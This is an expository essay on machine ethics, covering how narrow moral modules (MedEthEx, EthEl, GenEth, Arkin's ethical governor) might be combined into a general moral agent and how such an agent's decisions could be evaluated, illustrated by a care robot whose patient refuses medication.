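# Building a General Machine Moral Agent from Narrow Moral Modules, and Showing That It Acts Well

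## What would a general machine moral agent have to do?

Machine ethics draws on artificial intelligence, philosophy and cognitive science to study how to give machines some capacity for moral reasoning and choice, as distinct from how people ought to use machines. An artificial moral agent is a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it decides what to do. Most of the agents researchers have built so far are narrow. They work in a single domain, such as reminding patients about medicine, or apply a single moral theory.

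A general moral agent would decide acceptably across domains, including in situations its designers did not foresee. Those unforeseen situations are the main reason to want one. Anderson and Anderson, in their edited collection *Machine Ethics* (2011), compare a cash machine with a robot that looks after elderly people. Designers can anticipate everything a cash machine might do, so they can build in safeguards beforehand. But a care robot has to weigh several morally significant factors at once, and nobody is likely to have listed all the situations in which it must do so.

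### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Discussions of how much ethics a machine could have usually start from a classification that James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, published in 2006. As Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, lays it out, an *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether anyone intended them or not. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time qualifies. So do the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in Qatar's camel races. An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine whose designers put ethical considerations, usually about safety, into its workings: a device that warns pilots when they fly too near the ground, or a cash machine that pays out the right amount. (Nothing inside the cash machine represents honesty. It just counts correctly.)

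An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and determine what to do. When principles conflict, it can work out a resolution that fits the facts. A *full ethical agent* makes these judgments too, but also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is roughly the capacity to have thoughts about something. Moor's prime example is a normal adult human.

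Moor allows that one machine can be more than one kind of agent, and that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. People argue more over the line between full ethical agents and the rest. Some hold that only full ethical agents are ethical agents, and others that no machine could ever become one. Moor treats both as "bright line" arguments. He replies that a chess program has neither consciousness nor free will, yet plays well because it receives adequate information and processes it well. He therefore recommends explicit agents as the target for research, and leaves open whether a machine could become a full one.

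Writers on moral machines often say that such a machine must find the best action and justify it. Both requirements go back to Moor, though his version of each was weaker.

The demand for the *best* action comes from the concept of the explicit agent. In Anderson and Anderson's summary of the 2006 paper, such an agent calculates the best action much as a chess program calculates the best move. It represents the situation, knows which actions are possible, and assesses them by some ethical theory. But Moor did not think that competence requires finding the best action. In his 2009 magazine article *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, he grants for the sake of argument that no algorithm tells us exactly what to do in every situation. He points out that people manage to act ethically without one, and that computers often produce acceptable answers where no procedure for the best answer exists.

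Moor wrote that full ethical agents can "in many cases" provide some justification for their judgments, but later summaries dropped the qualification. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), describes full agents as resembling humans in being able to make ethical judgments and justify them. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* defines them as machines that make explicit moral judgments and justify them, and leaves out consciousness and free will. Moor expects explicit agents to offer justifications too, so justification is not what separates them from full agents, although someone who read only the Robohub definition would conclude that it is. He expects this of explicit agents because he wants to use their justifications as a test. People disagree about ethics, so comparing a robot's decisions with human decisions may settle little,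 and he thinks assessing the robot's reasons would be more convincing. A robot whose justifications matched those of good human decision-makers would have established its competence, inductively, but only for that area of decision-making. Excellent reasons about medication, for example, are no evidence of competence in disaster relief.

### A patient who refuses her medication

Robohub's *Survey* (2016), by Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems, describes Annie, an elderly woman who lives at home in the care of an advanced robot. The robot's main duty is to guarantee her safety and well-being, which includes reminding her to take her prescribed medicine. One day she refuses to take it. We can extend their story by having Annie ask the robot not to tell her family.

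Suppose the robot has three moral modules, which are components that make or inform moral decisions within a limited scope. The health module counts the risk of a missed dose against any action that leaves the pill untaken. The autonomy module counts in favour of accepting Annie's refusal. The privacy module counts against telling others about it. The robot could accept the refusal and stay silent, explain the risk and ask again in an hour, call the doctor, or message her daughter. These actions, together with the norms, values and reasons that bear on them, make up the normative space of the case. Calling the doctor is harder to judge because Annie's request covered only the family. Much also depends on facts the robot may not have, such as what the drug is for and whether Annie understands the risks of refusing it.

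All of this is plausible. Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video of a simple reminder robot that was then in production. The robot asks a woman to show her empty pillbox and lectures her on the importance of her medicine while a relative watches over the internet. Nothing in the video suggests that she knows the relative is watching.

Moral philosophers approach the question of what Annie's robot should do in several ways, and Zhong and colleagues sketch the ones that machine ethicists use most.

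Consequentialists judge an action by its outcomes. In utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, the best action is the one that produces the greatest net well-being for everyone, so Annie's health, her distress and her daughter's worry all go into one sum.

Deontologists judge an action by whether it follows the moral rules or duties that apply. Some duties hold only between particular people, such as a parent's duties to their own child. If the robot has promised Annie that it will stay silent, it may have a duty to keep that promise even when breaking it would do some good.

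Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what a person with virtues such as justice, courage and temperance would do. In Annie's case, they would ask how a good carer would treat her.

Particularists reject universal principles and treat all of these theories as rules of thumb. They hold that each case needs its own evaluation and that a consideration favouring an action in one case may count against it in another.

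*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) identifies the lack of a widely accepted ethical theory as the main obstacle to programming a settled doctrine into a machine. One popular way around this obstacle comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties, any of which a stronger duty can override. Philosophers now speak of *pro tanto* reasons, which count for or against an act but can be outweighed by other considerations. Susan Leigh Anderson prefers Ross's approach to any theory with a single absolute duty, but she notes that Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty should prevail when duties conflict.

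### Five meanings of "module"

Annie's robot needs such a procedure too. *Integration* means joining several modules so that they produce one decision, and an *arbitration rule* is the procedure that settles the decision when they disagree. How hard these are to design depends on what the modules are, and the literature uses "module" for at least five different things.

Some modules hold the rules of a domain, such as traffic law for driving or the principles of biomedical ethics for nursing. Others each contain a moral theory. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, modelled Kantianism, divine command theory, utilitarianism and egoism in a common format for an agent to use in its reasoning. They object to agents with only one theory because few people will agree with the results.

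A module can also stand for a single value or duty. ACCOMPANY (2014), a European project on care robots for older people, used six values, including autonomy and independence. It defined autonomy as being able to set goals in life and choose the means, and independence as being able to carry out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources. By these definitions, when it comes to her secret, Annie has autonomy but lacks independence, because she cannot keep it unless the robot cooperates. A module that merged the two values would lose this difference.

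*Building Jiminy Cricket* (2018) instead divides the work by stakeholder. It proposes a "moral council" inside the machine that represents parties such as the government regulator and the people who deal with the machine directly. The parties may not share an ethical theory, so a stakeholder module can contain a theory module.

Finally, some modules each handle one step of reasoning (perceiving the situation, judging it, acting, or explaining). *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) presents an architecture of this type. A moral module determines which types of action are permissible, a decision-making module picks the most effective permissible action, and a guard enforces the result. Jahn and colleagues object to the usual practice of combining these steps in one opaque function, because it erases accountability and stops engineers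 from testing the parts separately.

Annie's robot has value modules. "Health" could name a domain, but here it names something that matters in the case, alongside autonomy and privacy. The kind of module matters because a finding about one kind may be false of another. Domain modules can often work separately, in which case integration is little more than sending each case to the right module. Value modules all bear on the same case, and they routinely conflict. A correct output from the privacy module is only a pro tanto reason, whereas a theory module returns a complete verdict on what to do. Two theories that disagree also disagree about what makes actions right, so splitting the difference may produce an action that neither endorses. A compromise between stakeholders has the advantage that actual people might accept it as fair. Modules for steps mostly pass results along, and they typically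 fail through an early mistake that every later step inherits. If the robot mishears Annie, good judgment in later steps won't help. So showing that a chain of perceiving, judging and explaining runs reliably doesn't show how to weigh Annie's health against her privacy.

### What "optimal" and "justified" can mean

An action can be optimal by a stated standard, or it can be the morally best thing to do. A simple utilitarian standard shows the difference. For each person whom an action *a* affects, estimate the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure, its duration and its probability, multiply the three, and add up the results:

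value(*a*) = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The action with the highest total is optimal by that standard, and anyone with the same estimates can check the arithmetic. This does not settle whether the action is morally best. A deontologist may well say it is not if it means betraying Annie's confidence. Jahn and colleagues likewise call an action "instrumentally optimal" when it is best by a stated standard, in their case how well it serves the system's goal within moral limits.

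The choice of standard can reverse the answer. In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) gave 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, one of eight versions of a story about a patient who refuses medication. The carer was a human or a robot, and either respected the refusal or put the patient's health first. Participants found respecting the refusal more morally acceptable, and rated the carer who did so as warmer but less competent and less trustworthy. A designer who optimised for moral acceptance and one who optimised for trust could therefore build robots that treat Annie in opposite ways, each optimal by its designer's standard. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and acquaintances, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Even if it does, ratings are evidence of what people approve of, which may not be the same as what is right.

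Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, would draw the distinction differently. They treat ethical theories as efficient strategies for agents with limited resources, each suited to certain demands, rather than as competing accounts of moral truth. On that view, it makes sense to ask how well an agent reasons given the computation available to it. But this is one more stated standard, and someone who thinks one of the theories is true has no reason yet to accept it in place of the moral question.

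Justifying a decision is different from explaining or tracing it. Suppose the robot messages Annie's daughter. An *explanation* is an account of what caused the decision. Perhaps the health module misread the dose and returned a risk score high enough to override the others. *Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct from records which inputs, modules and rules led to the message. A *justification* is an account of the reasons that make the decision right or acceptable. For example, Annie was in immediate danger without the drug, and only her daughter could reach her in time. Engineers might trace every step of a decision that nobody could defend. A machine might also give good reasons that played no part in its decision, and Moor's test, which assesses the quality of the reasons, would not by itself detect this. Susan Leigh Anderson's requirement is stricter because the machine must state,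 in understandable language, an acceptable principle that it actually used.

### Three answers

Researchers disagree about whether to build a general moral agent and, if so, from what. One option is to assemble it from modules. Stenseke (2025) takes a similar view in *How to build nice robots*, arguing that a generally capable moral machine should integrate rule-following, the calculation of consequences and the cultivation of character. A second option is to develop one general system and let moral competence grow out of its general abilities. Stenseke also reports research suggesting that humans have no separate moral faculty, which gives this option some support. A third option is to keep machines to narrow moral tasks and leave the rest to people. Susan Leigh Anderson leans towards this one. She expects machines to work in limited domains, and warns against letting them act autonomously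 where people disagree about correct behaviour. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins go further and reject the usual reasons for building moral machines. As Stenseke reports their view, a heart monitor can do its job without being able to reflect on right and wrong, and should report to the doctors, who make the moral decisions.

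## What have narrow moral modules managed so far?

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have been building moral modules since at least 2004. Their first program, Jeremy, made utilitarian calculations from a user's rough estimates of pleasure and likelihood. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) concluded that a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person. The Andersons dropped the theory because it can permit killing one person to save five. They turned to Ross's duties, which come with no procedure for settling conflicts between them, and tried to learn one from cases on which ethicists agree.

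### One dilemma, three duties

The result was MedEthEx, an advisory program that handles a single dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

MedEthEx scores both actions on three duties, taken from the four standard principles of biomedical ethics with justice left out. On avoiding harm, an action scores −2 if it will probably lead to severe, preventable harm and +2 if it will probably prevent severe harm. The scale for doing good works the same way, with improvements to the patient's quality of life. On respecting autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently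 free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

With three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit and two kinds of refusal, there are 18 possible cases. The researchers trained MedEthEx on four:

- A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. (Accept.)
- A patient refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because of a false rumour that it is unsafe. (Accept.)
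- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer. (Try again.)
- A patient with a large growth on his face refuses simple surgery that could transform his life, and his doctor puts the refusal down to depression. (Try again.)

For each case the program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. It then uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules, to find a principle that endorses all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. MedEthEx learned to prefer one action to another if any of these conditions holds:

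- It is better on autonomy by at least 3.
- It is worse on harm by at most 1, on benefit by at most 3 and on autonomy by at most 1.
- It is better on harm by at least 1, and worse on autonomy by at most 2.
- It is better on benefit by at least 3, and worse on autonomy by at most 2.

In plain English, the worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or forfeit a large benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept it.

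As a new case, suppose Annie's medicine prevents severe harm and also makes her somewhat more comfortable, but she refuses it because a neighbour wrongly told her that the manufacturer had recalled it.

| | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Accept | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference | +4 | +2 | −2 |

Trying again is better on harm by 4 and worse on autonomy by only 2, which meets the condition about harm. Accepting Annie's refusal meets none of the conditions, so the advice is to try again. If Annie instead knows that the drug is safe and refuses it for reasons she has thought through, accepting her refusal scores +2 on autonomy, and the other scores stay the same. Accepting is then ahead by 3 on autonomy, which is enough by itself to change the advice to accepting, however bad the consequences for her health.

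So the decision depends entirely on whether her refusal is fully autonomous. The user has to judge that, by answering questions that MedEthEx turns into scores. This is reasonable for an adviser, but a robot alone with Annie would have to make the judgment itself, and it is arguably the hardest part of the case.

The program doesn't just give each duty a weight and add up the scores. Anderson and colleagues report that fixed weights cannot capture how the duties relate, and two of the 18 cases show why. In one, the refusal isn't fully autonomous, accepting it would do mild harm, and no benefit is at stake. The right answer is to try again, which is ahead by 2 on avoiding harm and behind by 2 on autonomy, so avoiding harm must weigh more than autonomy. In the other, the refusal is fully autonomous and the harm is severe. The right answer is to accept, although trying again is ahead by 4 on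 avoiding harm and behind by only 3 on autonomy, so autonomy must weigh more than avoiding harm.

Four training cases were enough to settle all 18, though half of the 18 involve a fully autonomous refusal and have the same answer. The researchers took the correct verdicts from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from their own project's ethicist, so the principle reproduces one fairly coherent body of expert opinion. MedEthEx stayed a prototype, but the idea has had at least one successor, METHAD, a medical ethics adviser that starts from the same four principles and learns with a fuzzy cognitive map. This is a network whose nodes represent the features of a case and whose links represent how those features influence one another.

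### From advice to action

EthEl, the Andersons' next system, applied a learned principle to its own behaviour. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes how it oversees a patient's medication. A human overseer enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do and the number of hours until the harm reaches that level. EthEl uses the principle to decide how often to remind the patient and when to notify someone such as a doctor. It was evaluated on example scenarios.

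The Andersons later put a principle of this kind on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, with six possible actions and seven duties. The robot scores every action on every duty and sorts the actions by comparing them in pairs. In one worked example, reminding the patient scores +1 on honouring commitments and every other action scores −1, so the robot gives the reminder. Notifying the overseer scores −2 on autonomy, while warning the patient scores −1. None of the seven duties is about privacy. If Annie asked this robot to keep her refusal from her family, her request could affect its decision only if somebody had counted it as a commitment or a matter of autonomy.

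MedEthEx and EthEl started with a fixed list of duties, but GenEth, a general ethical dilemma analyser (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), starts with none. An ethicist enters a dilemma and two possible actions, then adds cases one at a time, and GenEth builds the duties, scales and principle as it goes.

GenEth's main example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the right answer is to leave the driver alone. Taking control and leaving the driver alone score the same on preventing collisions and staying in lane, but leaving the driver alone scores 2 points higher on autonomy. GenEth starts with a principle so loose that it ranks every action above every other, then raises the minimum for each duty until the principle no longer endorses the wrong answer. In this case, requiring the preferred action to be at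 most 1 point worse on autonomy rules out taking control.

In the next case, the driver keeps drifting out of lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. The existing rule excludes this because taking control is worse on autonomy by 2. GenEth adds a second way for an action to win, which is to be better at staying in lane by at least 1. It also tightens the old rule, which no longer favours leaving a drifting driver alone.

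GenEth can also detect contradictions. If the ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the description is missing a relevant difference, and the ethicist has to add a duty or extend a scale. This seems to be the system's most useful feature for ethicists, because they have to say what the difference is.

GenEth can't detect that a case is missing. It learned a principle from six driving cases. The principle ranks one action above another if the first meets any of five conditions, which include being better at staying in lane by at least 1 and being better at preventing imminent harm to people by at least 1. Suppose a driver is about to swerve out of the lane to miss a child, and the car could take control and stay in the lane. Staying is better for lane-keeping and swerving is better for preventing harm, so the principle ranks each action above the other. None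 of the six cases involved a conflict between these two duties. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything a driving system would do, and they expect further cases to refine the principle. Adding a case like this one would presumably fix the fault, but someone would have to think of it first, and a general moral agent is supposed to handle situations nobody has thought of.

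### The test against ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles on 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all the questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88%) matched GenEth's. On every question, a majority of the ethicists chose GenEth's answer.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. Each dilemma offers two actions, so a system that answered at random would agree with the ethicists about half the time, and GenEth did much better than that. But roughly 60% of the questions were cases from GenEth's training, where it was bound to give the answer its trainers considered right. Only about eleven questions were new, two of them in assisted driving,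 which is a very small sample.

The experts disagreed most often about reconsidering treatment, which is MedEthEx's dilemma. Yet the researchers had originally chosen medicine partly because biomedical ethicists agree with one another more than other applied ethicists do. The explanation offered is that the subject is ethically sensitive, and that an autonomous system is less likely to work there anyway. That may well be so, but the best-developed example in this line of work still comes from the domain where the experts agreed least.

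Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to relying on ethicists' intuitions at all. They point out that irrelevant features of a situation can sway moral intuitions, and they doubt that professionals do better than anyone else. Their evidence for this doubt is indirect, because the review they cite, as they admit in a footnote, compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't study their intuitions. They add that the method gives no guidance where ethicists disagree. The Andersons reply that machines shouldn't make decisions in such cases, but Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may be in a position where not choosing is itself a choice.

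They also object to the scoring of autonomy. In their example, a company gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, because this will please the press and raise the share price for 10,000 shareholders. They argue that to forbid this, the system would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001, whereas −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. The objection fails as stated, because the learned principles don't add scores up. In MedEthEx, a lead of 3 on autonomy decides the case, whatever the benefit on the other side. But the system still has to account for the number of people affected, and Anderson and colleagues include it in the score for each duty. Someone must therefore decide how to represent 10,000 small gains on a scale that ends at +2, and the learning algorithm cannot make that decision.

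### Rules written by hand

Hooker and Kim propose that programmers derive rules from a consistency test, which requires that a person's reasons for acting still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Programmers can also take rules from existing law. The best-known example is the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed for armed military robots.

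The governor sits between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposes actions. It lets the robot fire only if at least one rule of engagement requires the action and no prohibition, such as one from the laws of war, applies. If the action passes, the governor searches for the weapon and firing position that would achieve the aim with the least harm to civilians, and it blocks the shot if even that harm would be disproportionate.

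The governor's logic differs from GenEth's in ways that matter for combining modules. GenEth compares two actions and can rank one above the other even when both are terrible, whereas the governor can reject every option and by default does not fire. The governor's prohibitions are also absolute, so no military advantage can override them. In the Andersons' systems, a duty gives only a pro tanto reason, which other duties can outweigh. The robot's calculation of consequences applies only to actions the governor's rules already allow.

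Rules from a legal code have an authority that the opinions of a few ethicists lack, and an engineer can point to the rule that blocked an action. But applying them requires knowing the facts. A rule against attacking civilians is useful only to a robot that can already tell who is a civilian. The law also doesn't cover most of everyday morality. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of lying, which is legal in most contexts, although people would be outraged by a machine that constantly deceived them.

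Designers can use the same kind of logic outside war if they write the rules themselves. One system in the survey, which builds on Arkin's work, mediates between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Each of its rules is an obligation or a prohibition (against yelling, for example) with a set response when something triggers it. A later paper by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, instead uses cases from several ethical frameworks to guide a robot, because people do not agree on which moral theory is correct.

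### How typical are these systems?

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched for every implementation and found 49 papers describing 48 machines, the newest from 2018. About half used a single type of ethical theory. They classify fifteen entries as deontological, nine as consequentialist, two as particularist, and none as relying on virtue ethics alone. About a quarter combine theories. Virtue ethics has become more popular since. Zhong and colleagues list seven works that use it, six of them published after 2018, though they intend their survey to be representative rather than complete.

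Almost three in four of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues examined weren't specific to any domain, but those systems aren't necessarily general. A paper that proposes a method for machine ethics as such, and illustrates it with a runaway trolley, counts as having no domain, although nobody has shown that the method works in several. A paper can also be classified both ways. Zhong and colleagues list the paper on EthEl under general rules, because of Ross's duties, and again under domain-specific rules, because of the principles of biomedical ethics.

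Over half of the systems had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. About half of the rest were tested, and the others had formal proofs, which show only that a system obeys its specification. The survey classifies six systems as having been compared with expert judgment, including MedEthEx and GenEth. So despite its weaknesses, the GenEth test is among the better evidence the field had produced by then.

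### Start narrow, or stay narrow?

There are strong practical reasons to start in one domain. Anderson and colleagues began with an adviser for a small group of users and a finite set of circumstances, so they could list every possible case. The users could supply facts that the machine couldn't perceive, and take over whenever ethicists disagreed. A narrow scope also makes it possible to specify a fair test. Tolmeijer and colleagues want domain experts to compile typical cases with agreed answers, because the field has no benchmarks. Anderson and Anderson also expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another, which would make machine ethics easier than human ethics if they are right.

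In a 2020 survey, Vivek Nallur speculated that domain-specific ethics might be a stepping stone towards machines that behave ethically. The Andersons' work gives this some support, but mostly the method carried over from one domain to the next. GenEth learned a separate principle for each of its four domains, and nobody expected the one for driving to settle questions about medication. Tolmeijer and colleagues likewise warn that a process that works in one domain may not transfer to others. A designer could build a hundred good modules this way and still have no principle for a case outside all of their domains.

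Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins reject the usual reasons for building moral machines, including preventing harm and earning public trust. They argue that preventing harm is a matter of safety, and that a machine can be safe without moral reasoning. They place the burden of proof on machine ethicists and hold that commercial development of moral machines should stop until someone meets it.

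Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied that there are strong reasons to continue developing such agents responsibly. They also want to ask which kinds are appropriate, in which contexts and for what purposes, rather than whether to build them at all. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that keeping machines from acting means giving up benefits, such as the reduction in accidents that autonomous cars could bring, and that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension.

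Much of this dispute seems to depend on whether a machine can hand a moral decision to a person in time, and without already having made it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's heart monitor usually can, and a hospital patient expects it to. This is harder for Annie's robot, because one of the questions to be decided is who should hear about her refusal. If its designers have it report every refusal to her family, the robot does no moral reasoning of its own, but the designers have still decided against her. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept this and say that the decision belongs with the designers. That answer is fair as long as the designers can foresee the cases, but it is doubtful that they can in a private home.

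### Knowing which module to use

People have always specified what kind of case these systems were handling. MedEthEx handles only one dilemma. In GenEth, the ethicist defines the domain by entering the dilemma and its two possible actions. All 28 test questions came from domains for which GenEth already had a principle, so the test could not show whether a machine would pick the right principle for a situation, such as the one about medication rather than the one about search and rescue. More broadly, in about three of four systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed, a person has to prepare the input by hand to some extent.

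Cases that span two domains are harder still. In one of GenEth's driving cases, which comes close to spanning two, a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car should not take control. GenEth gets this right because an ethicist noticed that a life might be at stake and added a duty to prevent imminent harm. But suppose the passenger is conscious, understands the danger and asks the driver to turn back because he doesn't want treatment. The driving principle includes a duty to respect the driver's autonomy but none to respect the passenger's. The treatment principle covers his refusal, but it can only compare accepting the refusal with trying again to change his mind, so it can't be used to decide whether the car should let the driver keep speeding.

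## How can separate moral modules be joined into one agent?

The simplest arrangement uses one module at a time. A selector classifies the situation, passes it to the module for that class and carries out its recommendation. If Annie's robot also drove her to appointments, a selector could send questions about pills to a treatment module and questions about speed to a driving module, so the robot would never have to reconcile the two modules' recommendations.

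This fails when a case belongs to two classes, such as the one where the passenger wants the speeding driver to turn back from the hospital. The designers could write another module for each overlap, but even ten domains make 45 pairs, and some cases will involve three or more domains.

A selector matters even more when the modules contain moral theories. Rautenbach and Keet designed their common format so that an agent could switch easily between theories, and they work through what each theory would recommend in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway train is heading for five people, and an automatic system acting for the train company can divert it onto a track where it will kill one worker. The utilitarian module recommends diverting it, because fewer people die. So does the egoist module, because five deaths would make a worse headline for the company than one. The modules for divine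 command theory and Kantianism recommend leaving the train alone, the former because diverting it is a direct killing and the latter because it treats the worker as a mere means. (Many Kantians would dispute that, since the worker's presence does nothing to save the five.)

So whoever chooses the theory decides whether the worker lives, and the modules don't help them choose. Rautenbach and Keet configure the agent to reason on behalf of a particular party, such as the company, a patient or a family. This at least makes it clear whose ethics the machine follows, but it doesn't explain why the machine should follow the company's.

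### Ethics as a limit on the task

A different approach leaves the machine's ordinary task in charge and restricts how it may pursue it, as Arkin's governor does for armed robots. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2020), in *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, state the general form as an optimisation problem. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state the system could be in, and Π is the set of all policies. V^π measures how well a policy performs the task, and ρ(π) is a moral principle that every policy either satisfies or violates. The system has to solve:

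maximise V^π over all π in Π, subject to ρ(π)

Any ethical theory can supply ρ, provided someone can express it as a test on policies. For a theory like Ross's, Svegliato and colleagues attach a penalty to each neglected duty and set a tolerance τ. A policy passes if

Σ d(s) × J^π(s) ≤ τ

where the sum runs over all states, d(s) is the probability that the system starts in state *s*, and J^π(s) is the total penalty it should expect from there on. In their demonstration, a simulated robot crosses a library under two duties, to operate quietly and to respect people's personal space. It takes a longer route than it otherwise would. They call the resulting loss of task value the "price of morality", which here is 12.7, or 15.2%.

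This division of labour is attractive because engineers can work on the task while ethicists work on the principle, and everyone can see how much task performance the principle takes away. But sometimes no policy satisfies the principle. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise its engineers and ethicists to reconsider the design, but that doesn't help a robot that is already alone with Annie. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes a learning agent by Emery Neufeld that can still act in this situation. It estimates how many norm violations each action will lead to, discards the actions above a limit, and picks the best of the rest for its task. If every action is above the limit, it keeps those with the fewest expected violations. Because it counts violations without weighing their severity, it prefers one grave violation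 to two trivial ones.

The constraint also has to settle conflicts between duties, which it does by comparing each action's penalty with a tolerance. Suppose telling Annie's daughter carries a penalty of 3 for breaking a confidence, and staying silent carries a penalty of 4 for leaving Annie at risk. With a tolerance of 5, both actions are allowed, so the robot can choose whichever suits its task. With a tolerance of 3, it must tell the daughter. With a tolerance of 2, neither action is allowed, so the system is unrealizable. Somebody has to choose the two penalties and the tolerance, and those choices determine how the conflict is settled.

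Some duties don't work as constraints on how an agent does its task. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz considers a delivery robot that crosses a narrow bridge, where it could knock someone into the river. Sometimes it also comes across a person already in the water. Not pushing people is plausibly a limit on how the robot delivers its package, but rescuing someone requires it to stop delivering. If the person can't get out of the water but isn't going to drown, the robot ought to help eventually, yet no finite wait violates that duty, so a constraint that only rules out violations never makes the robot help.

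### Putting it to the vote

If the modules are on an equal footing, they can vote. Each one assesses the case, and the robot does what the majority recommends.

Suppose all three of the robot's modules accept that it should alert the family if, and only if, the risk to Annie is serious (*p*) and she lacks the capacity to decide for herself (*q*). They disagree about the facts:

| | Serious risk (*p*)? | Lacks capacity (*q*)? | Alert the family? |
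|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes | No | No |
| Privacy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most modules accept the first condition for an alert, most accept the second, and yet most reject the alert. These majority judgments are inconsistent, even though each module's own judgments are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The designers could have the modules vote only on whether to alert the family. The robot would then stay silent, but it couldn't justify its silence from the majority's views, because a majority of modules judge that the risk is serious and another majority judge that Annie lacks capacity. The designers could instead have the modules vote on those two conditions and let the robot draw the conclusion. It would then alert the family for coherent reasons, even though two of its three modules would vote against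 the alert.

A third possibility is to let each module vote only on matters within its competence. The health module is presumably the most reliable on the risk, and the autonomy module on capacity. If each settles its own question, the risk is judged serious and Annie is judged to have capacity, so the robot stays silent and can explain why. This seems the most sensible procedure for the case. But it isn't really voting, and someone has to decide which module is competent on what. The privacy module also loses all influence on the outcome, which its designers may not have intended.

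The result of a vote also depends on how the designers divide moral concerns into modules. If they split the health module into one for safety and one for comfort, and both return what the health module returned, the vote on the alert becomes a tie even though Annie's situation is the same.

### Weighing theories by credence

A vote also treats a mild preference like a strong one. To avoid this, the modules can return scores and the agent can add them up. When the modules are moral theories, the best-known rule of this kind is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. A theory's choiceworthiness score for an action is how strongly the theory favours it, and a credence is how likely one thinks it is that the theory is true. The agent multiplies each score by the theory's credence and picks the action with the highest total:

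EC(*a*) = Σ credence(*T*) × score of *a* under *T*

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in theory A and 0.4 in theory B. Action X scores 10 under A and 0 under B, while action Y scores 0 under A and 10 under B. Weighted by credence, X gets 0.6 × 10 = 6 and Y gets 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent does X.

If we double all of B's scores, Y gets 0.4 × 20 = 8, which beats 6, so the agent does Y. But B is still the same theory, because it ranks the same actions in the same order and by the same proportions. B's scores can be compared with one another, but neither theory determines how many units of A's rightness equal one unit of B's. Without that conversion rate, the sum has no definite meaning.

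Some pairs of theories overlap enough for their scales to be compared. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count can line up their scales using the value of human happiness, on which they agree. A utilitarian and a Kantian agree on much less. For theories like these, defenders of the rule have proposed normalisation, which means rescaling the scores so that each theory's scores have the same spread.

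The simplest version sets each theory's best option to 1 and its worst to 0. X then gets 0.6 and Y gets 0.4, and doubling B's scores makes no difference. But suppose the robot notices a third option, Z, which scores −90 under A and 5 under B. The rescaled scores for X, Y and Z become 1, 0.9 and 0 under A, and 0, 1 and 0.5 under B. The totals are 0.6 for X, 0.94 for Y and 0.2 for Z. Adding Z therefore makes the robot switch from X to Y, even though Z has the lowest total.

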